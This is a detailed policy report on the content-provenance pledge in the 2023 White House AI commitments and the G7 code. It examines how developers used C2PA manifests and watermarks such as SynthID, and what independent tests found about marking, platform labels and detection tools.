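# C2PA and the 2023 voluntary AI commitments: what developers promised on content provenance and whether they delivered

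## What the 2023 pledges asked for, and where C2PA comes in

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House about how they would build and release AI systems. Nine more companies joined over the following year. Commitment 5 concerns provenance, which is information about where content came from and how it was made or changed. The signatories promised to give people a way to tell when audio or visual content is AI-generated. In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, published a code of conduct for AI developers after talks called the Hiroshima Process. Developers are asked to do much the same under Action 7 of that code.

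The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry body that publishes an open technical standard, usually also called C2PA. Software that follows the standard attaches a signed provenance record to a file. These records are known publicly as Content Credentials. C2PA appears in neither the White House text nor the G7 code, but many developers cited it as their way of keeping the promise. Whether it was a good way depends on what these records can do and what the companies promised.

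### How a C2PA record works

The record is called a manifest. It is a block of data, usually inside the image, audio or video file, with three parts: the assertions, the claim and the claim signature (C2PA, 2026, technical specification version 2.3). Assertions are statements about the file, such as which camera took a picture or which edits someone made. The claim lists the assertions, and the signature covers the claim, so later tampering can be detected.

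Only two kinds of assertion are compulsory, according to a C2PA white paper (2025). One records actions, such as the signer's tool having "created" or "edited" the file. The other, the hard binding, ties the manifest to one file with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's data. If the data change at all, the code no longer matches. When an AI system performed an action, a dedicated field in the manifest identifies it as AI work, according to C2PA's explainer for newcomers. A manifest can also list "ingredients", the earlier material behind a file, which can include a user's prompt to an image generator.

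The signer is whoever holds the private signing key. For an AI-generated picture, that would ordinarily be the company that runs the image generator, not the person who typed the prompt. The signer's certificate is the same type that web browsers use to check that a site is genuine. C2PA keeps its own list of authorities it trusts to issue these certificates, but it wrote that list into the standard only in January 2024, after the first fifteen companies had made their pledge. It ran the list informally until it opened a public conformance programme, in which makers of signing and checking tools submit evidence that their products follow the rules.

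To check a manifest, a viewer needs an application that verifies the signature and the certificate behind it, tests whether the hash still matches the file, and then displays the assertions. The viewer learns who signed the record, what the signer stated, and whether anyone has altered the file or the record since. The check does not establish that the statements are true. The viewer can conclude little from a missing manifest because use of the standard is optional, and C2PA warns against judging a file's trustworthiness purely by whether it has one.

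A watermark, by contrast, is a signal in the image, sound or video itself, often one that people cannot perceive, and is read by a detector. A manifest can hold a detailed history, but it is metadata, and C2PA concedes that people can remove it. A watermark typically carries far less information, perhaps only an identifier, but it stays in the content when the metadata is removed. C2PA's specification allows an invisible watermark to act as a "soft binding", which software can use to find a stored copy of the manifest when the original is no longer in the file. A fingerprint, computed from the content and looked up in a database, can serve the same purpose. C2PA calls a manifest with such a backup a durable Content Credential.

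### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* contains the full text of the eight commitments. Commitment 5 opens with a promise to "develop and deploy" mechanisms that let users understand whether audio or visual content is AI-generated, "including robust provenance, watermarking, or both". A developer could therefore in principle keep this promise by using signed metadata alone or a watermark alone.

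Commitment 5 doesn't cover text, so a company can leave its chatbot's prose unmarked without breaking it. Several news reports got this wrong. Bartz and Hu, in *OpenAI, Google, others pledge to watermark AI content for safety*, a Reuters story from the day of the announcement, reported that the seven companies would watermark "all forms of content", including text. DW's *AI* (2023) repeated the error, though it also quoted a White House official explaining that the pledge "applies to audio and visual content". The most likely source of the confusion is the White House's own press summary, which mentions only "content", without specifying audio or visual. The summary survives in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI policy documents.

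The preamble is also broader than Commitment 5, which covers only AI-generated content. The preamble describes a duty to make it easy for users to tell whether audio and visual content is original or "has been altered or generated by AI". A photograph retouched with an AI tool falls within that aim, but the White House did not say how much retouching would make it AI-generated and so bring it under the commitment.

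The remaining clauses are more concrete. The mark, whichever kind a company chooses, should name the service or model that made the content, but it need not identify the user. C2PA fits this well, since a manifest can name the generating tool and the core standard does not cover the identity of the people involved. Companies "will also develop tools or APIs" to determine whether content came from their system. (An API lets other software send requests to a system.) This duty is separate from marking, so a company that marked every image would still fall short if it never built a detection tool. The clause does not specify who must have access to the tool. On a literal reading, a detector open only to the company's staff or selected partners might be enough, though it would do little for the users the commitment is meant to help.

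The last pledge is to work with "industry peers and standards-setting bodies as appropriate" on a technical framework for distinguishing AI-made content from content made by users.

### Which systems the promise covers

The first of three limits on these pledges is the scope line at the top of the July document. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The examples given of that frontier are GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator. Commitment 5 applies this limit by referring to systems "within scope". In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine therefore read the commitments as covering only the next generation of models. Products already on the market in July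 2023 could stay unmarked indefinitely.

CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, thought that narrower systems without the breadth of GPT-4 would also fall outside the pledge. That reading seems too strict for image generators, because the White House gave them their own benchmark, DALL-E 2. It is more plausible for sound and video, because the scope line includes no example of a voice cloner or video generator. It is therefore unclear what such a system would have to surpass to be covered, even though cloned voices and fake videos are among the content readers would most expect the pledge to cover.

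The marking duty also covers only systems "introduced after the watermarking system is developed", and companies have no deadline for developing one. Taken literally, this allows a developer that is still working on its watermark to release new generators without marks in the meantime. The clause refers only to a watermarking system, so it is not explicit about companies that chose metadata, though the sensible reading is that it covers either method.

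The document also exempts audiovisual content that is "readily distinguishable from reality", or that a company designed to be easily recognisable as made by its AI. The White House gives the default voice of an AI assistant as an example. An obvious cartoon would presumably also qualify. The exemption makes sense for a policy about deception, but it leaves the developer to judge what would fool people. A generator that produces both cartoons and photorealistic scenes would need to sort its output or mark everything.

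Companies signed in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first, on 21 July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined on 26 July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues count only eight of the sixteen as developers of audio or visual models, so several signatories had little content to mark.

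The second group signed the September version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which repeats Commitment 5 word for word but changes which models it covers. A new model has to outdo only the signing company's own "current most advanced model", not the whole industry's best, so the commitment can cover more models from companies behind the frontier. For example, it would apply to a new model from Stability AI, which makes image generators, if the model beat Stability's own best. The July text would have exempted that model if it was weaker than the industry's best.

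The September threshold depends on what "current" means. If it refers to the date of signing, the pledge covers every stronger model the company released afterwards. If the comparison moves forward with each release, the pledge covers only new flagships, and a smaller or cheaper image generator might never qualify. The July threshold is less ambiguous because it names models from mid-2023, but it has lost most of its practical effect as developers have replaced that generation. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) reports Apple's signature without specifying which threshold applies.

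Both versions are meant to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues take effect. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI has since been rescinded, but Wang and colleagues point out that this did not undo the companies' pledges. They also stress that the White House created no mechanism for monitoring the pledges, and there is no penalty for breaking them.

### The G7 version

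The White House had consulted Japan and other allies on the commitments and presented them as a complement to the Hiroshima Process. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* covers the subject matter of Commitment 5 in Action 7, on authentication and provenance, and Action 10, on technical standards.

| | Commitment 5 (White House) | Actions 7 and 10 (G7) |
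|---|---|---|
| Content | Audio and visual only | AI-generated content in general, with no exclusion of text |
| Method | "Robust provenance, watermarking, or both" | "Reliable" authentication and provenance mechanisms, such as watermarking |
| Qualifier | None on feasibility | "Where technically feasible" |
| Identifier | Service or model; no identifying user information needed | The same, in nearly the same words |
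| Detection tool | Companies "will" develop one | Organisations should "endeavor" to develop one that users can use |
| Systems | Models above a stated level of power | "The most advanced AI systems", with no stated threshold |
| Standards | Work with peers and standards bodies on a technical framework | Work with standards bodies; help develop interoperable international standards |
| Company signatures | Sixteen, in three rounds | None on the code |

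The G7 code is broader but less strict. It covers text and does not exempt content that nobody would mistake for reality, but the phrase "where technically feasible" gives developers an excuse whenever a method does not work well. It uses a weaker verb for the commitment on detection tools, but states more clearly that the tools are meant to let users check content for themselves. Action 7 also encourages labels or disclaimers, though these are for telling users that they are interacting with an AI system, not for marking pictures that circulate online.

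No company signed the code in the way that sixteen signed the White House text. The code refers to organisations that "may endorse" it. The G7 heads of government welcomed it in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) and called on developers to commit to applying it. It is therefore harder to call a company's failure to follow Action 7 a broken promise, unless the company made that promise elsewhere.

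### Where C2PA enters, and what "robust" means

C2PA is relevant to both texts because of their clauses on standards. It describes itself as a "standards defining organization", which makes it a natural candidate for the kind of body that Commitment 5 and Action 10 refer to, and its specification aims at the interoperability that the G7 wants. *Leading AI Companies Sign US Government Commitment* (2023), from the US standards institute ANSI, highlights the standards clause in the White House pledge. The wording of both texts would fit other standards just as well. Joining C2PA addresses only the standards clause. A company can belong to C2PA for years without attaching a manifest to any content, so membership is poor evidence that it has kept the rest of Commitment 5.

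Attaching manifests goes much further, but whether it meets the pledge depends on the meaning of "robust", which the White House left undefined. A company relying on metadata alone can reasonably argue that metadata is enough. The pledge allows provenance or watermarking, so provenance without a watermark must be able to satisfy it, and signed metadata was an established form of provenance. C2PA manifests are also robust in one sense, because nobody can alter the record or the file without breaking the match between them.

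C2PA manifests are much less robust against loss. Anyone who strips the metadata also removes the disclosure. Even without interference, a manifest that lacks a trusted time-stamp becomes invalid when the signing certificate expires, according to C2PA's white paper. The stated goal of Commitment 5 is that people should be able to understand when content is AI-generated, and a record that is gone by the time they see the picture does not help them. C2PA's remedy for removal is to add a watermark or a fingerprint.

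The wording could mean resistance to forgery or resistance to removal. The purpose of the commitment favours the second, since the person it is meant to protect usually sees a copy that other people have passed on. On that reading, metadata alone is a weak form of compliance, though it would be hard to call it a clear breach. Wang and colleagues criticise the commitments more generally for often being vague about what would satisfy them. They recommend that future commitments specify both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

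A manifest helps a viewer only if the sites and apps between the generator and the viewer keep it, and at least one of them displays it or lets the viewer inspect it. Neither the White House text nor the G7 code requires platforms to preserve or show provenance data. This is true even for signatories such as Meta and Google, which run some of the largest platforms. Commitment 5 covers what their AI systems produce, so a social network that deleted every manifest on upload would not breach it.

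## How developers used C2PA to carry out the pledges

Commitment 5 has four parts: marking, identification, detection and work on standards. C2PA helps with all four, most with identification and least with detection, which is left largely to the developer.

### What C2PA supplies for each duty

C2PA gives developers a ready-made record for marking content, which their generators can sign and attach to every file without any action by the user. The standard has a place for a watermark but doesn't supply one, so a developer that wants one has to find it elsewhere.

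C2PA works best for identifying the tool that made a piece of content. OpenAI began attaching manifests to images from its DALL-E 3 model in early 2024. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI equips DALL-E 3 with C2PA metadata to increase transparency*, the manifests named the model for images made through the API, and both the model and ChatGPT for images made in ChatGPT. Naming both went slightly further than the promise. OpenAI treats detection of its own watermark only as evidence that one of its tools processed the content. It doesn't show how much of the content the tool made.

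OpenAI says its signals contain no details about the user, the organisation or the prompt. This is OpenAI's choice, since C2PA's format allows much more information. Goldman (2025) reports in *Big Tech's standard for fighting AI fakes puts privacy on the line* that the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, has warned that the records can include location, timestamps and links to identity systems.

C2PA's contribution to detection is a public website called Verify, which displays the manifest of any file a visitor drops into it. Amazon sends its customers there. Verify works only if the file's manifest is intact, so a company would have a weak argument that Verify alone is enough. Reading an invisible watermark takes a separate detector, which the developer or its watermark supplier has to provide.

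C2PA is itself the forum where companies can carry out their pledge to work on standards, and a seat on its steering committee is the easiest evidence for them to cite.

### Who adopted what, and when

Adobe and Microsoft founded C2PA with Arm, the BBC, Intel and Truepic in February 2021, more than two years before the White House announced the commitments. Adobe has since built C2PA manifests into its own generators. For example, every image generated by the AI assistant in its marketing software automatically gets a manifest, according to Adobe's *C2PA metadata in AI Assistant*.

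OpenAI announced on 6 February 2024 that images from ChatGPT and its API would carry C2PA metadata. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Announces Watermark For Authenticating DALL-E 3 Images* reported OpenAI's warning that the metadata was "not a silver bullet", because most social media platforms remove it and screenshots don't preserve it. OpenAI joined the C2PA steering committee on 7 May 2024.

When Google took its seat on 8 February 2024, it was still "actively exploring" how to bring Content Credentials into its products (C2PA, 2024). It already had its own invisible watermark, SynthID, developed by its AI lab Google DeepMind. According to Adobe (2024), by September 2024 Google was planning to show C2PA information in Search, use it in its ad systems and perhaps tell YouTube viewers when a camera had captured a video. A year later, its Pixel 10 phones supported the standard. Much of this C2PA work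 involves reading other companies' manifests or helping to verify real photographs, which is useful but doesn't mark the output of Google's own generators, which is what Commitment 5 is about.

The same caution applies to Meta, which joined C2PA on 5 September 2024. C2PA credited Meta with using Content Credentials to help label AI images on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Such labeling is a platform's job, and Commitment 5 does not require it. C2PA did not say in the announcement whether Meta's own image generators attach manifests.

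Amazon joined a week later, on 12 September. Its Titan Image Generator already put an invisible watermark in images by default, as C2PA noted, and Amazon now added manifests. According to AWS's *Announcing Content Credentials for Amazon Titan Image Generator* (2024), these record the model, the platform and the type of task. Amazon then had both methods named in Commitment 5, though the announcement covers only images.

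Apple was the slowest of the large companies. It signed in July 2024, and at the end of that year Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that it had met any part of Commitment 5. In June 2026 Apple (2026) announced that pictures from Image Playground, its image generator, would carry a hidden SynthID watermark. Photographs that users edit with its AI tools would carry one too, although Commitment 5 covers only fully generated content. The software came out on 14 September 2026, more than two years after Apple signed. Apple's announcement mentions neither C2PA nor a tool for checking the watermark. Apple also seems to be taking its own approach to authenticating camera photos. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication* (2026) describes a separate system with a similar purpose to C2PA's.

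Less evidence is available about Stability AI. Wang and colleagues scored the signatories on public evidence that they had kept each commitment, and their published averages imply that Stability AI met three of the four points they checked on provenance by the end of 2024.

### OpenAI's change of approach in 2026

For more than two years, OpenAI relied on metadata to mark its images. On 19 May 2026, it began adding Google's SynthID watermark, alongside the C2PA manifest, to images from ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and its API. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) also reports that the company opened a preview of a public verification tool and completed C2PA's conformance process, which is meant to give platforms a trusted way to read its manifests and pass them on.

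The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* described the last of these as OpenAI joining C2PA, but OpenAI had joined two years earlier. The article is more useful on SynthID, which it says had never before appeared in the output of a major Google rival.

OpenAI says it added the watermark because metadata is "not foolproof". People can strip metadata, uploads and downloads can lose it, and resizing, format changes or screenshots can break it. OpenAI wants the manifest and the watermark to each work when the other fails. The reasoning is sound, but OpenAI had already described the same weakness on the day it adopted C2PA, 27 months earlier.

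The verification tool matters more for the pledge because it is the clearest case of OpenAI publicly carrying out the detection duty. Its predecessor was a classifier that estimated from the picture alone whether DALL-E 3 had made it. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught about 98% of DALL-E 3 images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of non-AI images, according to OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It also flagged 5–10% of images from other companies' generators, and it was open only to approved applicants, such as research labs and journalism nonprofits. The new tool looks for OpenAI's own signals instead, and anyone can upload a file.

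The tool recognises only content from OpenAI, so it is less useful to someone who finds a suspicious picture and doesn't know which generator made it. This doesn't breach Commitment 5, which covers only the detection of each company's own output.

OpenAI widened the scheme on 31 July by adding SynthID to audio and offering checks through an API. By November it had extended the tool to PDFs. OpenAI's audio carries a watermark but no manifest, so the company does not use C2PA to mark the audio portion of the "audio or visual" content in the pledge. OpenAI has discontinued Sora, its video generator.

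OpenAI exempts API models that it is about to retire, including two image models, from the scheme. Coverage also varies for customers who use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, and OpenAI refers them to Microsoft. Both companies signed the White House pledge, which does not specify who must mark the output when one signatory sells another's model.

### What happens to one ChatGPT image

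Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a picture of a flooded street and downloads the file. Going by the examples OpenAI published in 2024, the manifest records the OpenAI tool used, the image's date, and actions such as creating the image and converting it to another file format. If the user then has ChatGPT add a boat, the manifest records that edit too.

The SynthID watermark in the pixels shows only that an OpenAI tool processed the image, not whether ChatGPT generated the whole scene or retouched a real photograph. How much a viewer can learn depends on what happens to the file next.

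| What happens to the image | Manifest | SynthID watermark | What OpenAI's tool can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it is the original download | Intact | Present | Both signals |
| A site removes the metadata on upload | Gone | Likely to survive | The watermark only |
| Someone takes a screenshot | Gone | Designed to survive, but may be harder to detect | Usually the watermark only |
| Someone screenshots it, then crops or compresses it heavily | Gone | May be undetectable | Possibly nothing |

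In the two middle cases, the viewer can't see the date, the edit history or the name of the OpenAI tool used, but can still learn that the picture came through OpenAI, which is the core of what Commitment 5 promised. When the checking tool finds no signals, OpenAI draws no conclusion, because someone may have removed them. The survival estimates are OpenAI's own, and neither its announcement nor its help page gives a success rate for images.

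Even OpenAI's own products may drop the manifest. In *Are C2PA metadata chunks intentionally stripped from images uploaded to ChatGPT?*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user described uploading an OpenAI-generated picture back into ChatGPT. OpenAI's verification tool found both signals in the original file, but the copy available inside the chat had apparently lost everything except the data needed to display it. This is one person's report, though it is consistent with OpenAI's warning about uploads.

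A ChatGPT image from 2025 had a C2PA manifest but no SynthID watermark, so a screenshot would remove the mark that OpenAI relied on.

### Binding rules that now cover the same ground

Part of the pledge has since become law in the EU. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December under amendments that EU lawmakers passed in the summer, according to the law firm Steptoe. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

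The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, explains how companies can comply. It calls for marking that is "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible". This wording is close to the G7's, and the code covers text, as Action 7 does. The Commission's list of signatories, updated on 18 November, includes Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, but not Adobe, Amazon, Apple or Stability AI. Companies are free not to sign, but the legal duty applies to them either way.

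California's AI Transparency Act is closer to Commitment 5. It applies to generators with more than a million monthly users and covers images, video and audio but not text. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure that names the company and the system, and must offer the public a free detection tool. The disclosure must be very hard to remove, as far as technically feasible, a point the White House left open with the word "robust". An amendment signed in October 2025 moved the law's start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU duty.

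Commitment 5 of the White House pledge probably still applies in most of the United States. A company could now argue that these laws have replaced it, since the pledge was to last only until regulation caught up. The EU duty covers everything in the pledge's marking clause and also covers text. But the companies made their promise to the US government, and EU law does little for American viewers if a company limits its marking to Europe. California's law is a better candidate to replace the pledge, though it protects only that state's residents and leaves out smaller generators. The pledge may matter less for products that carry the same marks everywhere.

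The change of administration did not end the pledge either, since the companies themselves made the promises. But it may have removed the political pressure that was the pledge's only backing.

### How much the pledges caused

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon all joined C2PA's steering committee between seven and fourteen months after pledging to work with industry peers and standards bodies, so the pledges may have prompted them to join. The pledges cannot explain why Adobe and Microsoft backed C2PA, since both had done so by early 2021.

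The timing suggests a link between the pledges and the companies' decisions to join C2PA, but the companies did not mention one when they joined. C2PA's announcements about Google, Meta and Amazon do not mention the White House or the G7, and neither does OpenAI's post from the day it took its seat. The closest is a remark by Laurie Richardson, a Google vice-president, that responsible AI involves "working with others in the industry" on transparency, which resembles the standards clause but does not cite it. Image generators were also spreading quickly in those months, which gave companies reasons to act apart from the pledges. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report publicly on what they did for each commitment, partly to show whether the commitment changed their behavior. Without such reports, the dates support, at most, the conclusion that the pledges may have sped up the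 growth of a standard that was already gaining members.

The EU's deadline, rather than the 2023 pledges, may explain the steps developers took in 2026. OpenAI added SynthID to its images eleven weeks before the marking duty took effect, and Apple announced its watermark eight weeks before. The law is unlikely to be the only reason, because OpenAI's May post, as first published, gave the fragility of metadata as the reason, and the company marks images and audio worldwide. By June, however, OpenAI's *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) presented the same work as support for the EU code. Google did the same when it signed the code in July. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Massin (2026) cites both C2PA and SynthID but complains that overlapping labels and disclosures could confuse people.

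Text allows the clearest comparison between the White House pledge and the EU law, because only the law covers it. OpenAI had a text watermark by August 2024 and called it "highly accurate", but held it back. It worried that people could defeat the watermark by translating or rewording the text, and that it might stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI to write. In October 2026 it announced text watermarking for ChatGPT only in the EU, citing compliance with the AI Act. The technology was still far from reliable. In OpenAI's tests at a 1% false-positive rate, before any strengthening for weaker languages, detection rates ranged from 42% of passages in Romanian to 69% in Spanish. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Anthropic also set out how it would mark its chatbot's text as the Act's marking duty took effect.

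## What tests of real content found

Developers' announcements describe what their tools are supposed to do. Testing whether a viewer can tell that a picture is AI-generated requires making one, posting it and checking what the viewer sees.

A fair test starts with an image or video made with a signatory's tool and downloaded in the normal way. The remaining steps have to be done in order because each result affects how to interpret the next.

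| Step | What a failure shows | Whose failure it is |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the file for a manifest and a watermark | The developer left it unmarked, or used a mark that outsiders cannot read | The developer's |
| Post the file and look for a label | The platform did not read the mark, or read it and displayed nothing | The platform's, if the file carried a mark |
| Download the posted copy and inspect it again | The platform removed the metadata, or the watermark did not survive processing | The platform's for lost metadata, the developer's for a weak watermark |
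| Try the developer's detection tool on both files | The tool is missing or unreliable, or the mark is too fragile | The developer's |

Developers mark content by putting a signal in the file, and platforms label it by showing viewers a notice. Commitment 5 does not require labeling. A tester who doesn't check the file for a mark before uploading it can't tell whether the platform ignored a mark or the developer never applied one.

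How a file is saved can affect whether it keeps its manifest. With OpenAI's Sora, the download button kept the manifest, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a file without one, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*. A forum post, *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, reports finding C2PA metadata only in Sora videos downloaded without the visible watermark, although OpenAI had claimed that all Sora videos carried the metadata. Each was a quick check by one person. If they are right, some clips left OpenAI's own site without a manifest, though many would still have had the visible logo.

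### Marks in the generators' output

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) ran the broadest test of generators, reported in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*. They made at least two images with each of 50 widely used systems, one from the prompt "A PhD student" and one from a request for an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then checked the metadata, ran C2PA's Verify tool and looked for the invisible watermarks that had public detectors. Only 19 systems (38%) used machine-readable marks. Twelve of these relied on metadata, five of them in C2PA form.

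The 38% figure is a poor measure of whether companies kept the pledge, because most of the 50 systems belonged to companies that never signed it. The sample included image tools from five signatories, and all five marked their images. Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI used C2PA, Stability AI used an invisible watermark, and Google combined a watermark with ordinary metadata. The study accepted a company's documentation as evidence of marking, so it could overstate how many systems marked their images, but it could also have missed undisclosed watermarks.

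Marks were much rarer when someone other than the developer ran the model. The researchers used test pages on the model-sharing site Hugging Face to generate images with three versions of Stable Diffusion, the model family associated with Stability AI, and found no marks. All three versions came out before Stability signed the pledge, so it did not cover them.

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) includes a smaller test of 17 photorealistic images and videos from ten tools. Fifteen files carried machine-readable signals. The other two, from Luma, had only a visible watermark. Luma did not sign the pledge.

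Seven of the files came from signatories' tools, and all seven had some kind of mark. Google's image and video each had a manifest and a SynthID watermark. OpenAI's ChatGPT image also had both, but a Sora video made through OpenAI's developer site had only the manifest. Adobe's image and video also had only the manifest. Meta's image had ordinary metadata identifying it as AI-made, but no C2PA signature. Meta has said it also adds an invisible watermark, but at the time of the 2025 study it had not shared a detector, so outsiders couldn't confirm this.

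The signatories therefore did fairly well on marking, at least for images from their main products. Their weak point was relying on metadata alone. Neither study tested Amazon's or Apple's generator.

### Whether platforms showed a label

Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, ran a much larger test of platforms. Over three weeks it made 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 32.8%. Indicator published the results on 23 October 2025.

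Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled content from its own in-app tool but no other AI videos. Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own generators, which is hard to excuse because each company controlled both the generator and the platform.

Meta, Pinterest and TikTok declined to comment on the record, but they did not dispute the findings and told Indicator that labelling was a work in progress. Google, LinkedIn and OpenAI did not respond. Andy Parsons, who runs content authenticity work at Adobe and helps lead C2PA, said that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it internally without showing it to users. If so, some labels were missing because of product decisions rather than technical failures.

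The 32.8% figure depends on which tools and platforms Indicator tested. It also doesn't distinguish platforms that ignored a mark from generators that failed to supply one.

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), from the same month, avoided the second problem by inspecting the file first. Its reporters made one Sora video, confirmed that the manifest named OpenAI as issuer, and posted the video to eight platforms. Only YouTube added a disclosure, putting the words "Altered or synthetic content" in the description, where viewers had to click to find them. All eight platforms removed the manifest that OpenAI had attached. One clip can't give a reliable labelling rate.

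Indicator repeated its audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. According to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved since October. Labelling also varied with the device used for the upload.

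Part of the problem was that companies used different kinds of metadata, according to *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) from IPTC, the body behind a common photo metadata standard. Meta's generator recorded that an image was AI-made in ordinary IPTC metadata, while Google and OpenAI put the same information in a C2PA manifest. Instagram seemed to read only the IPTC field, and LinkedIn only C2PA. LinkedIn therefore recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but not Meta's images. Pinterest read both formats but could not interpret Google's more complex manifests.

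The finding about Instagram is awkward for Meta, because in 2024 C2PA had credited the company with using Content Credentials to inform its labels. It also casts doubt on how well the companies followed the pledge's clause on standards, since nearly three years after Meta, Google and OpenAI signed, their systems still could not reliably read one another's marks.

### The September 2026 test

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded their 17 files on 21 September 2026, seven weeks after the EU's marking duty took effect. They used an empty account with standard settings and checked for automatic labels 24 hours later. The platforms had labelled 36 of 59 uploads (61%): 14 of 17 on Instagram, 10 of 17 on TikTok, 7 of 17 on X and 5 of 8 on YouTube, where they could upload only the videos.

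For the pledge, the files from signatories' tools matter most. Platforms labelled 17 of those 24 uploads, or 71%.

| Developer | Instagram | TikTok | X | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Google | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Meta | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | Not tested |
| OpenAI | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 |

Instagram's result looks much better than in March, though seven files are a small sample for comparison. It shows some of its AI labels only in the post description.

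TikTok's misses are harder to understand, because both OpenAI files had manifests that C2PA's Verify tool could read, and TikTok says it uses C2PA metadata to detect AI content. It had joined C2PA's steering committee in July, when C2PA praised its "early and scaled implementation" of the standard. YouTube also missed OpenAI's video, although since May it had not let creators dispute labels based on C2PA metadata, according to EMARKETER's *YouTube’s automatic AI labels test creator, advertiser trust*. YouTube did label the Luma video, which had no machine-readable mark, so it must have used another method for that one.

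The researchers then downloaded the posted copies where they could. Platforms had stripped most of the original signals, but Google's and OpenAI's detection tools could still find their own companies' signals. This independently supports OpenAI's claim that SynthID survives uploads that destroy a manifest, although only four of the original files carried SynthID. TikTok consistently added its own C2PA record to files it had labelled, so downloaded copies still carried a disclosure. YouTube did so only for some posts.

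### Whether the detection tools worked

Developers have made less progress on their promise to build detection tools. The Washington Post reported that in October 2025 OpenAI could detect invisible marks in Sora videos only with an internal tool. OpenAI released a public tool in May 2026. Meta and TikTok also introduced detectors around the summer of 2026, about three years after Meta signed the commitments, according to the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026), the association of European public broadcasters.

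Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS surveyed the available detection tools in August 2026, just after the EU and California rules took effect. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* covers 13 companies, five of which signed the White House pledge (Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). Seven of the 13 appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Since only five had signed the pledge, not all seven were breaking a commitment. Only one of the other six companies had a tool that recognised every image from its own generator.

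The article reports 243 tests, and according to its summary, the testers "fooled all but one" of the detectors. That wording suggests they altered some images first. Because Commitment 5 sets no accuracy standard, missing a heavily altered copy is easier to defend than missing an untouched original, which would be a plain failure of the tool.

In a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, Google's chatbot Gemini recognised all five images from Google's own generator after NewsGuard had removed their watermarks, presumably the visible ones. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT missed 92% of the Sora videos NewsGuard gave it. OpenAI doesn't claim that ChatGPT can recognise OpenAI's content, so this did not test the company's official detector, but people who receive a suspicious video may well ask ChatGPT about it.

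### The labelling promises of 2024

Although a missing label does not by itself breach Commitment 5, it can breach promises that the platforms made separately.

In February 2024 Meta announced that it would label AI-generated images on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It began in May, relying on industry-standard signals and users' own disclosures. LinkedIn started showing a C2PA tag on AI content the same month, but warned that it could not yet identify all such content, according to MediaPost's *LinkedIn Begins Labeling AI-Generated Content*. Also in May, TikTok became the first social media company to agree to label AI content using Content Credentials, Fortune (2024) reported. By mid-2025, nine of the 40 platforms surveyed in *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) said they looked for signals embedded in files.

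Google promised less, as the C2PA plans in *How we’re increasing transparency for gen AI content with the C2PA* (Richardson, 2024) included no AI labels for YouTube. In the same post, Google cited its progress on the White House commitments, so it connected this work with the pledge.

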